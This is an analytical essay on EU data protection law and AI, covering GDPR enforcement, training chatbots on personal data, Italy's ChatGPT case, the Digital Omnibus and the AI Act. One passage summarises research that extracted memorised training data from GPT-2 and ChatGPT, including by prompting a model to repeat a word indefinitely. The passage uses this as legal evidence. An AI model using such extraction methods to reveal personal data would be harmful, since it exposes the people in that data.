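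Writing about the Digital Omnibus, Berjon cites a Commission estimate that all of its simplification packages, including those on subjects other than data, would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs. Berjon argues that this saving, about 0.07% of the EU's economic output, is too small to justify weakening a fundamental right. Supporters of the reform could reply that the GDPR's administrative costs matter less than the apps it deterred developers from writing.

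### Too little money or a bad design

Defenders of the GDPR argue that its principles are sound and that governments have given too few resources to the authorities that should enforce them. Evidence on cookie banners gives this some support. Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found that websites offered a way to refuse cookies more often where the authority had handled more cookie cases. The correlation was moderate (0.42, where 1 is perfect), and stronger (0.62) for countries whose authority had published guidance.

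The French results, by contrast, seem to show that guidance had little effect. The CNIL published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply, but the researchers saw no comparable jump in compliance after either date. Compliance rose sharply only after the CNIL fined Google and Facebook at the end of 2021 for making refusal harder than acceptance. One of the researchers works for the CNIL, although the finding is unfavorable to the agency. The French sample was also small, with 81 sites that had a banner throughout.

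These correlations do not show that enforcement caused the improvement. A country whose people care about privacy may have both an active authority and careful websites. Denmark had the best banners in 2024, with 61% offering a way to refuse, but the database listed no Danish fines over cookies. Slovakia reached 43% without any recorded cases or guidance, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere. The study also counted cases, not budgets, so it provides little direct evidence about funding.

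The French fines suggest that a lack of money is not the only obstacle to enforcement. The CNIL imposed them under the ePrivacy Directive, to which the lead-authority system does not apply, so it did not have to wait for the Irish regulator. The Commission's plan to move the rules on cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR would probably have ended this freedom. The Council's decision to keep those rules in the Directive therefore helps enforcement, a benefit that had little to do with the argument over cookie banners.

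Some critics blame the way regulators interpret the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators' "maximalist readings" made reform necessary and that the Council's draft would give the same regulators more power to interpret the rules. On this view, giving regulators larger budgets would worsen the problem.

More funding for enforcement can only fix failures that the law already forbids. A website that keeps tracking people who refused, without another legal basis, is breaking the law, and more inspectors could catch it. Much of the illegal tracking is therefore an enforcement problem. The consent problem is mostly one of design, because even a lawful banner takes seven seconds, and people still have to assess risks that depend on other companies' data.

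The cause of slow cross-border cases is harder to identify, because underfunding and complicated procedures both cause delay. Researchers could follow authorities whose budgets rose sharply and compare them with similar ones whose budgets did not. The best measure of compliance would be repeated inspections of randomly chosen companies, since the number of complaints depends on how willing people are to complain. If illegal practices became rarer where budgets had grown, the case for blaming underfunding would be much stronger. If larger budgets led only to longer case files, that would suggest the GDPR's design was more to blame.

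From April 2027, the procedural regulation will offer another test of whether cases were slow because of the old procedure or a lack of money. If cases become much faster while budgets stay the same, the old procedure was a large part of the problem. If only the well-funded authorities meet the deadlines, a lack of money was a large part of it. Researchers would also have to check what happened to the complaints, because an authority could meet its deadlines by dropping difficult ones.

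## 2022 to 2026: Generative AI under a law about personal data

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the EU's AI Act was still a draft, so the GDPR was the main law that Europe's data protection authorities could apply to ChatGPT. The GDPR applied because developers train large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, on huge collections of text, much of it about people.

Suppose Marta Ferrero is a retired chemistry teacher in Turin who has never used a chatbot. Her old school's website still has a short biography of her. A local newspaper once named her as a trade union representative, and in 2014 she wrote a blog post about her treatment for breast cancer. A former pupil asks a chatbot who she is. It correctly answers that she taught chemistry in Turin, but falsely adds that the school dismissed her for altering exam marks.

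### Collecting the biography

A crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, has collected all three texts. OpenAI collected text this way, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in its ChatGPT case. OpenAI told the Garante that it also used licensed material and text from its users and trainers.

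Copying a page about Ferrero is already processing, so the developer needs a lawful ground. It has no contract with her and cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, so in practice it must rely on legitimate interests. That ground requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people in its data. A bank can do this for customers it knows, but a developer does not know who is in its data, so it has to imagine an average person. It must also consider what people could reasonably expect, and Ferrero could hardly have foreseen in 2014 that her blog post would help to train a chatbot. The Garante thought that people who did not use ChatGPT had practically no expectation of this.

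The developer must also inform Ferrero, but it would first have to find out who she is and where she lives, and so collect more data about her. If informing people individually would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR lets a controller make the information public instead. OpenAI pointed to its research papers and articles, but the Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would look there. A notice on the company's website is easier to find, though mainly for people who already suspect the company has their data.

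Purpose limitation requires a specific purpose. The school published the biography for parents, and Ferrero wrote her post for other patients. The developer's purpose is to train a general-purpose model, which somebody may later use for translation, tutoring or screening job applicants. Collecting personal data for such open-ended uses comes close to the stockpiling that West Germany's constitutional court forbade in the census case. A developer could answer that it wants to learn how language works and has no interest in Ferrero. That answer is weaker if the model can reproduce information about her from its training data.

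Data minimisation, which limits processing to the personal data that is necessary, is hard to apply to individual pages of training text. Ferrero's biography is unnecessary, because a model trained without it would be practically identical. The same is true of almost every other page, but removing all of those pages would make training impossible. Developers therefore apply the principle to whole categories of text. OpenAI said it left out websites with large volumes of personal data and used software to remove some personal information at a later stage of training. Removing every name would have made the model useless for questions about people such as Galileo.

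The GDPR's rule on sensitive data fits generative AI worst. It forbids processing data about health, religion, trade union membership and some other matters unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", which may cover Ferrero's blog post. It does not cover the article about her union work, because the newspaper published it. A crawler cannot reliably tell these cases apart, and the Court of Justice interprets the sensitive categories broadly, as it did with the remark about an injured foot on Lindqvist's web page. Read literally, the rule would make it nearly impossible to train a model lawfully on the open web.

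### From the text to a false answer

To train a model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents them as numbers. The model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real one and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Afterwards the developer could delete the text and the model would still work. The model has no entry for Ferrero, but her biography has slightly changed many of its weights, as has everything else in the collection.

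When the pupil asks about her, the model calculates a likely answer one token at a time. The words "chemistry" and "Turin" may come from the biography. The claim that she was dismissed may not come from any specific text. Perhaps the model produces it because news stories that name a teacher are often about a scandal.

A joint taskforce of European authorities accepted in May 2024 that developers train language models to generate text and not necessarily to give accurate information. But it thought that users would probably believe the answers, and that warning them about errors did not release OpenAI from the principle of accuracy. OpenAI replied that no language model can be completely accurate, and cited a study from November 2023 in which its models made things up less often than their main competitors. The reply is reasonable, since the law requires only "every reasonable step", but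 it does not help someone if the model keeps repeating the same falsehood about them.

Ferrero's right to correction is hard to apply because there is no stored statement to correct. The welfare office in the benefit claim could replace an old address with a new one, but the chatbot generates its claim about the exam marks afresh each time. Retraining the model without her three pages would be very expensive and might change nothing, because none of them mentioned a dismissal. Researchers are working on "unlearning", which means adjusting a model's weights so that it loses particular information, but other researchers have often recovered the information that was supposedly removed.

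A developer can also filter the answers. In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could block answers about this person but could not correct the date alone. A filter on the name Marta Ferrero would block the true story as well as the false one, and would affect everyone else with that name. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which makes mistakes easier to correct if they come from a page the chatbot finds, but not if they come from the model's weights.

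In 1995, the EU stopped using files as its main test for whether data protection law applies, but the rights to see, correct and erase data still work best on something like a file, where a person can identify a specific entry.

### Whether the model itself contains personal data

If the weights are personal data, every company that stores a copy needs a lawful ground to do so, and an authority might order it to delete the model. If they are not, Ferrero has rights over the training text, the questions people type and the answers they receive, but not over the model.

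Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in a July 2024 discussion paper that storing a language model is not processing personal data. It argued that training breaks text into fragments and turns them into abstract mathematical relationships, none of which refers to a person. It also argued that a chatbot naming someone correctly does not prove that the information is stored, because the chatbot may have put a plausible sentence together by chance. The authority concluded that a company may lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully, although the training itself and the model's answers must still comply with the GDPR.

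Experiments suggest that the first part of this argument needs qualification. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text, then picked out 1,800 passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, email address, telephone number and postal address. Two years later, an overlapping team asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to print other text, and for about $200 the team extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data.

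However, models do not reproduce most of their training text. The same line of research found that larger models memorise more, and that models are far more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times. Unlike a politician's biography, which appears on hundreds of sites, Ferrero's probably appears on one, so the model may well have kept nothing of it that anyone could recover.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a position between these extremes in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024. Ireland's authority had requested the opinion during its talks with Meta about AI training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could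 extract personal data from it directly and that users could obtain such data through their questions, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Board also disagreed with Hamburg about the effects of unlawful training. A company that adopts another developer's model should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. In serious cases, an authority could order a developer to erase the model, if that were proportionate. But if the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful.

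The Board's test seems better than Hamburg's because it depends on what someone can extract from a model. Hamburg's argument from fragments would also apply to a compressed file, which looks like meaningless numbers until someone opens it. But it is hard to be confident that a model passes the Board's test. A model that is secure against every known extraction method in March may be vulnerable to a new one in June, much like the hospital's anonymised files. A small firm that downloads a model usually cannot inspect the training data to find out what to test for.

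In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case that both sides can use. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU's agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about sharing data with Deloitte.

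The court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB, because they expressed the commenters' opinions and the SRB could link the codes to names. They were not necessarily personal data for Deloitte, which might have had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters. The SRB still should have told the commenters about Deloitte, because the duty to inform depended on the SRB's position when it collected the data.

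A firm that downloads a model could therefore argue that the weights are not personal data in its hands, even if they are in the developer's. This argument works for information the firm cannot realistically extract, but not for a biography that the chatbot prints in answer to a simple question, because the biography includes the person's name and nobody needs a key to identify them.

Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image generator's model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The cases involved different models and different laws, so neither settles the question for personal data.

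### The ChatGPT case in Italy

The Garante acted before any of these questions had been answered. The table covers the case from the launch of ChatGPT to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT. It has no establishment in the EU, so every national authority can act |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug shows some users the titles of other people's chats |
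| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante orders OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocks access there |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante sets nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI must meet before the service can return |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns to Italy |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of breaking the GDPR |
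| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month information campaign; it announces this in December |
| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the Garante's decision |

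The Garante acted quickly at first, ten days after the bug and four months after the launch, using a law that predates ChatGPT by several years. The conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) closely match the problems in Ferrero's case. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users and give both a way to object. It had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their chats. It also had to let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased.

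OpenAI met most of the conditions within three weeks. It published a fuller privacy policy, chose legitimate interests as its ground for training and asked new users for their date of birth. It also created a form that let people in Europe keep their chats out of training, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to make corrections, which was the hardest requirement. The Garante let the service return anyway, accepting a promise to handle requests for erasure instead.

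The fine is weaker evidence that the GDPR can govern training. The Garante imposed €9 million for failings over the legal ground, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 for not reporting the data breach to it. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for mishandling the information campaign. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and some advertisements, but had not first agreed the content with the Garante, as the order required it to do.

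The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal ground for training before it began. This was a failure of accountability, and the finding leaves open whether legitimate interests could have justified the training. There was strong evidence that OpenAI had prepared poorly. The first draft of its impact assessment dated from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and the assessment itself from May. The company argued that it had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular, and the Garante replied that the law applies before a product succeeds as well as afterwards.

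The court did not examine these findings. It annulled the decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the case belonged to Ireland. The Garante had sent the question of accuracy to Ireland because it considered that violation ongoing, and had kept the violations it thought had ended before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. Following a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, it held that a case must move to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

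Almost three years after the emergency order, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. PPC Land notes that the question now falls, at least in principle, to Ireland's authority. The lack of a ruling is due more to the lead-authority system than to the GDPR's principles. Italy could act quickly in 2023 because OpenAI, like Google in France's case, had no lead authority yet. A company can evidently change its regulator during a case by opening an office, although the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

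Authorities have achieved more by negotiating and threatening than by imposing fines. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Ireland's authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to postpone training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta started in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and some technical safeguards. In August 2024 the Irish authority also went to court over the use of posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts. Such agreements can protect millions of people, but other developers can't learn from them what the law requires.

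In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne gave the nearest thing to a judicial answer when it refused to stop Meta's AI training and accepted that legitimate interests could justify it. The court reviewed the case only summarily, in urgent proceedings, so its ruling does not settle the question, even in Germany.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would settle several of these questions by amending the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that supporters say the package would save €5 billion by 2029. Apart from its provisions on cookies and automated decisions, it has three main proposals that matter for AI training.

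| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person | Keeps the present definition and adds rules on pseudonymised data |
| Ground for AI training | States that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest | Keeps a clause on this, with references to existing rights and duties |
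| Sensitive data in AI | Allows leftover sensitive data if the developer tries to avoid and remove them | Allows use in AI training, with added safeguards |

The Commission based its definition on rulings such as *EDPS v SRB*, but its proposed wording went further. For example, an advertising company might recognise phones by number and sell its records to a broker who can identify the owners. Under the Commission's text, the broker's ability to identify them would not by itself make the records personal data for the advertising company. Earlier Court of Justice rulings suggest that selling the records to such a broker might make them personal data for the company too.

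The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the change in a joint opinion. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states had opposed the change since February, and the Council's position of 21 October 2026 leaves it out. Instead, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the Board would give technical and legal advice so that organisations apply pseudonymisation the same way everywhere.

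The Council is closer to the Commission on training. Its clause would allow developers to train on personal data, even without pseudonymising them, if this is in their legitimate interest. In *AI*, a statement published two days after the vote, noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It says processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, including for people who were never customers and for messages they wrote decades ago. It also says the Council's added safeguards would change nothing, because they refer to existing duties.

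The main disagreement is whether anyone would still weigh the developer's interest against Ferrero's. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, which is also critical of the clause, reports that Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal ground. Article 6 includes the weighing of interests, so if that is right, noyb overstates the change. But a clause that singles out AI as a legitimate interest must have some purpose, and a developer would certainly argue that it gives their interest more weight. noyb also names Germany as a supporter, although Germany voted against the Council's position as a whole.

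The Omnibus would also define scientific research, a less prominent proposal that could matter almost as much. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that this would be the first binding definition in EU law. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. The Commission's definition includes research with a commercial aim, so a company that described its model training as research could have less trouble with purpose limitation.

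As of early December 2026, the European Parliament had not agreed on its position on the proposal, and it expects to do so in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament already approved the separate part about the AI Act in June 2026.

### Overdue adaptation or a weaker law

Supporters of the reform can argue that some of the present rules are impossible to follow. No developer can read the whole web to find every mention of someone's illness or union membership. If authorities enforced the rule on sensitive data literally, Europe would have no lawful general-purpose models, and since they do not, companies learn that they may ignore part of the law. Authorities could check compliance with a duty to avoid such data where possible and keep the rest out of a chatbot's answers. For Ferrero,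 this duty might mean that the chatbot never mentions her cancer, which is probably what she cares about most.

They can also say that the clause on legitimate interests mainly confirms what the European Data Protection Board and the Cologne court had already accepted. A small European developer without a large legal department would benefit from having it in the statute.

Critics answer that legislators worded the GDPR neutrally so that new techniques would have to meet old standards, whereas the Omnibus would lower the standards for AI because it cannot meet them. They also argue that this would give companies a reason to add AI to their products. An insurer studying customers' old emails could rely on the special clause if it used a language model, but would face the normal test if it used ordinary statistics. Wyber reports that more than 130 civil society groups and unions have called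 the package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU has attempted. noyb adds that it would most benefit American companies, which have had decades to collect data.

The case for adaptation is strongest on sensitive data, where the present rule neither stops the training nor protects the people concerned. It was weakest on the proposed definition of personal data, which would have reduced protection well outside AI, for example in advertising. The member states were right to reject it. The clause on legitimate interests is harder to judge until its wording is final. If courts must still weigh the developer's interests against the individual's, they could hold that a developer may train on Ferrero's school biography but not on her post about cancer. If the law presumes that the developer's interests prevail, she will have little protection beyond the right to object, which she could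 use only after finding out which developers have copied her pages.

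## 2021 to 2026: Data protection as a model for AI law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost three years after the GDPR began to apply. The Council of Europe, which had drafted the first data protection treaty, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. Both institutions borrowed from data protection law, though the AI Act drew more on its regulatory mechanisms than on its principles.

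### What the AI laws borrowed

The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, resembles Convention 108 in form. It binds states, which carry out its general principles through their own law, and countries outside Europe can join. It needs five ratifications to come into force, as Convention 108 did, but at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's list of treaty changes.

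| Feature | Data protection law | AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach abroad | The GDPR covers outsiders who sell to people in the EU or monitor them | Covers outsiders who sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce results for use there | Non-European states can join, as with Convention 108 |
| Highest fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million | Each state sets its own penalties |
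| Assessment in advance | Controllers assess risky processing | Public bodies and some companies, such as lenders, assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights | States must provide for assessments of the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Joint supervision | A board of national authorities can settle disputes by a binding vote | A board of national representatives gives advice | The parties meet in a conference |

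The 7% fine is for banned practices (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The Act sets lower limits for other violations.

The AI Act also departs from the GDPR where the GDPR had caused problems. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. A developer therefore cannot change its regulator by opening a branch in Dublin, as OpenAI in effect did in the ChatGPT case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

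### Risk classes and a computing threshold

Much of the rest of the Act comes from product safety law. A company that makes lifts or toys has to meet safety requirements before selling its products, and document that it has met them. It can then sell the products throughout the EU. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a training text for data protection professionals, explains how the AI Act applies this method to AI. Most duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on the "deployer", which uses the system. The controller under the GDPR is usually the deployer.

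The GDPR applies the same principles to all processing of personal data, whereas the AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Its examples of high-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants and assisting in robotic surgery. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act requires little of most other systems, perhaps a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and leaves their risks to existing law.

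Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance with the AI Act, so the Act relies on self-assessment, as the GDPR does. But it takes a narrower view of risk than the GDPR, mainly requiring providers to address risks that they can reduce by technical means or by supplying technical information. The GDPR can also require a company to take other measures, such as limiting how many employees may use a system, so a product that conforms to the AI Act may still break data protection law.

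The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by purpose, which does not work for a model that can be used for many purposes, and it barely covered chatbots. In early 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, still told Reuters that the Act would not deal with generative AI in depth. In *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo recount how quickly ChatGPT changed the legislators' approach. By December 2023, the legislators had agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models.

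All providers of these models must supply documentation and comply with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is similarly capable. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents.

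Data protection law has no comparable threshold, and this one would apply even to a model trained on text that contains no names. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Wolff and her co-authors objected that the 2023 draft confused a model's complexity with the breadth of its uses, since a simple model can have many uses and a complex one may have only one. The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it.

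### Whether the AI Act kept pace

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026 |
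| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which it adopted on 8 July 2026. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the duties were due. They also added the ban on sexual images and reduced paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

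The EU adopted the AI Act in just over three years, about a year faster than the GDPR. The Act also kept pace better than the GDPR on banned practices and general-purpose models. The first bans applied less than four years after the proposal, and the rules for general-purpose models applied 32 months after the launch of ChatGPT. If the new dates hold, the Act will have been slower than the GDPR on high-risk systems, its original subject. The rules on hiring software would apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, slightly longer than the GDPR took from proposal to application, and those on medical devices after more than seven years.

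The delay came more from the Act's product safety method than from any sudden change in AI. A provider that follows an official technical standard can presume that it meets the Act's requirements, so companies were waiting for the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The GDPR's broad principles are harder to interpret, but companies could apply them without waiting for technical standards.

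Extra time does not reduce the cost of meeting the duties. Mills cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers those duties excessive and most of the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Raposo concludes that the EU has only gained time.

### What the template claim has to assume

In a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes data protection law as a legal answer to "large-scale bureaucracies and automated personal data processing". That is almost exactly the historical claim. But a neighbouring footnote denies that the law is a best practice for regulating fast-moving technology, because "there is plenty to criticise". Anyone who wants to get from the historical claim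 to the template claim has to assume four more things:

1. AI's harms run through data about identifiable people.
2. The law can hold a controller with a stated purpose responsible.
3. General principles let regulators act before legislators do.
4. Enforcement follows in time to matter.

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum supports the assumption about harm by pointing out that the first legal challenges to threaten the existence of large language models came under data protection law. She thinks this happened because data protection law was a response to automation. She also warns that AI law may fail to achieve its aims if it does not build on data protection.

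McDougall (2023), in *More Speed, Less Haste*, adds that people who call for AI law mostly have in mind direct harm to individuals through the use of their data. McDougall, a former deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection authority, also doubts that anyone can define AI well enough to regulate it separately. When Idaho cut some people's medical assistance, it refused to explain the cuts because its software contained trade secrets. After a lawsuit, the software turned out to be a badly built Excel spreadsheet with incomplete data.

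A data protection law can cover a spreadsheet like that, but the AI Act probably would not. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The welfare office's program only added up incomes, so it would also fall outside the Act.

The best argument against using data protection as a model is that many of AI's dangers have little to do with personal data. Wolff and her co-authors describe the problems of regulating AI as broader and more uncertain than those of data protection. The GDPR regulates what goes into a system, but much of the danger lies in what people do with the output. For example, a chatbot can help someone write malicious software without using any information about the victims. McDougall accepts that the GDPR does not address harm to society or the environment, and that it works poorly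 when the victim is a group.

Yang and Yan reply that data protection was always concerned with collective harm, including the power that organisations gain by knowing more than the public. They think lawyers lost sight of this when they began to treat data protection as a form of privacy. The role of Hesse's first commissioner, who watched for shifts of power between parliament and government, fits their account. Even so, the GDPR applies only if somebody processes personal data, whatever social aims its drafters had.

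McDougall also defends the second assumption. The developer of a flexible model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it, but a company that uses the model to judge job applicants knows exactly what it is using it for. The GDPR therefore sensibly puts the main responsibility on that company. Yang and Yan would strengthen the GDPR by letting authorities demand a model's weights and details of its training data, penalise executives, and order a company to reorganise a faulty system.

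Data protection law requires a controller to have a specific purpose for processing personal data, but a general-purpose model has none. Wolff and her co-authors consider meaningful purpose limitation nearly impossible for such a model's training data. This objection is serious, but it also applies to the AI Act. The Act sorts systems by purpose too, and had to use computing power to classify models without one. If a shop turns a general customer-service chatbot into a tool for settling disputes, a high-risk use, the Act treats the shop as the provider. Both laws can assign responsibility once an organisation has chosen a use, but they have more trouble assigning it to the developer before then.

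### Acting early and acting in time

The evidence for the third assumption is fairly good. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the GDPR has no special rules for security cameras or monitoring at work, yet covers both when they record people. Data protection authorities supply the detail in guidelines, which they can revise faster than legislators can amend a statute. By 2018 the EU's authorities had jointly issued more than 250. An authority can also act quickly on general principles, as Italy's did when it issued an order against ChatGPT four months after the chatbot's launch.

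G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, describes drawbacks of this flexibility. Italy's authority also ordered the companion chatbot Replika suspended and blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but its orders applied only in Italy. Developers therefore face different interpretations of the same law in different countries. Some duties may also be impossible to fulfil, since nobody can ensure that a generative model never makes a false statement about a person. General principles let a regulator act before the legislature does, but they may leave companies unsure for years what they have to do.

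On enforcement, data protection law looks best when compared with a new AI regime. McDougall notes that most European authorities needed about 18 months to get up to speed with the GDPR, even though they already existed. A new AI regulator would first have to hire staff and write guidance. Wolff and her co-authors, who are otherwise critical of the GDPR, also expected it to be easier to enforce than the draft AI Act. Under the GDPR, an authority only has to show that a company trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis. It is much less clear how a regulator would prove under the AI Act that a developer had done too little about risk. They thought the AI Act might end up largely symbolic.

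The GDPR's record is still strong evidence against this assumption. The Facebook case took more than four and a half years, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. Yang and Yan treat overloaded authorities as a reason to invest in them. More money might shorten a case, but McDougall concedes that the GDPR's drafters did not foresee how fast a company could release a harmful AI system and others could spread it. A late ruling can still help someone who was wrongly refused a loan, but it does much less good once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model.

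### A hiring model that marks down long journeys

Suppose a chain of shops uses software to rank job applicants. The developer trains it on the chain's staff records and defines a "good" employee as one who is seldom late. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how such a definition can discriminate. Poorer employees may live further out and depend on unreliable buses, and people with an immigrant background may be poorer on average. The software learns to give lower rankings to applicants who live far away, including many immigrants who would have done the job well. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any mention of ethnicity in the records.

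As the controller under data protection law, the chain needs a lawful ground for using applicants' data, must tell them how it uses the data, and very probably needs an impact assessment, which has to consider discrimination. If no manager plays a meaningful part in the rejections, Article 22 applies, and rejected applicants can ask for an explanation and a human review.

These duties might not uncover the bias, because each applicant, like the man refused a loan, sees only their own result. The chain could look for bias by comparing results across ethnic groups, but the GDPR's strict rule on sensitive data, which is partly meant to prevent discrimination, discourages the chain from recording ethnicity. Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which should help.

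The GDPR also imposes few duties on a developer that sells the software and never handles the applicants' data. The AI Act would require the developer to check the training data for bias, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it. But the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review notes. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on data protection law and on discrimination law, which already prohibits discriminatory outcomes but helps only if someone can prove the discrimination.

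Data protection is a reasonably good model for AI law here, because the harm arises from the use of data about identifiable applicants and the controller has a clear purpose. But it imposes no duty on the developer and provides no reliable way to compare one applicant's treatment with another's.

### A postcode that pays its bills late

Suppose a furniture company buys a model built from anonymous, aggregated data. The model predicts that 80% of the people in a certain postcode pay their bills late, so the company stops delivering there. Residents who have always paid on time lose the service too.

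Data protection law applied when somebody collected the original payment records, and it would apply again if the company used the prediction to refuse a named customer. But the prediction is about a postcode, and Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that such a model is not personal data because it does not relate to an identifiable person. As long as the company makes decisions only about areas, it needs no legal basis under the GDPR and no impact assessment. Residents have no right as data subjects to see or contest the prediction, and a data protection authority would have no processing of personal data to investigate.

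Yang and Yan call this kind of grouping "social sorting". They mention British police maps that label neighbourhoods by crime level, which can affect local insurance premiums and house prices. They want impact assessments to consider harm to groups, and they want organisations to be able to bring cases without a named victim. Both reforms would help if a company used personal data at some stage, but neither would bring the furniture company's decision under the law.

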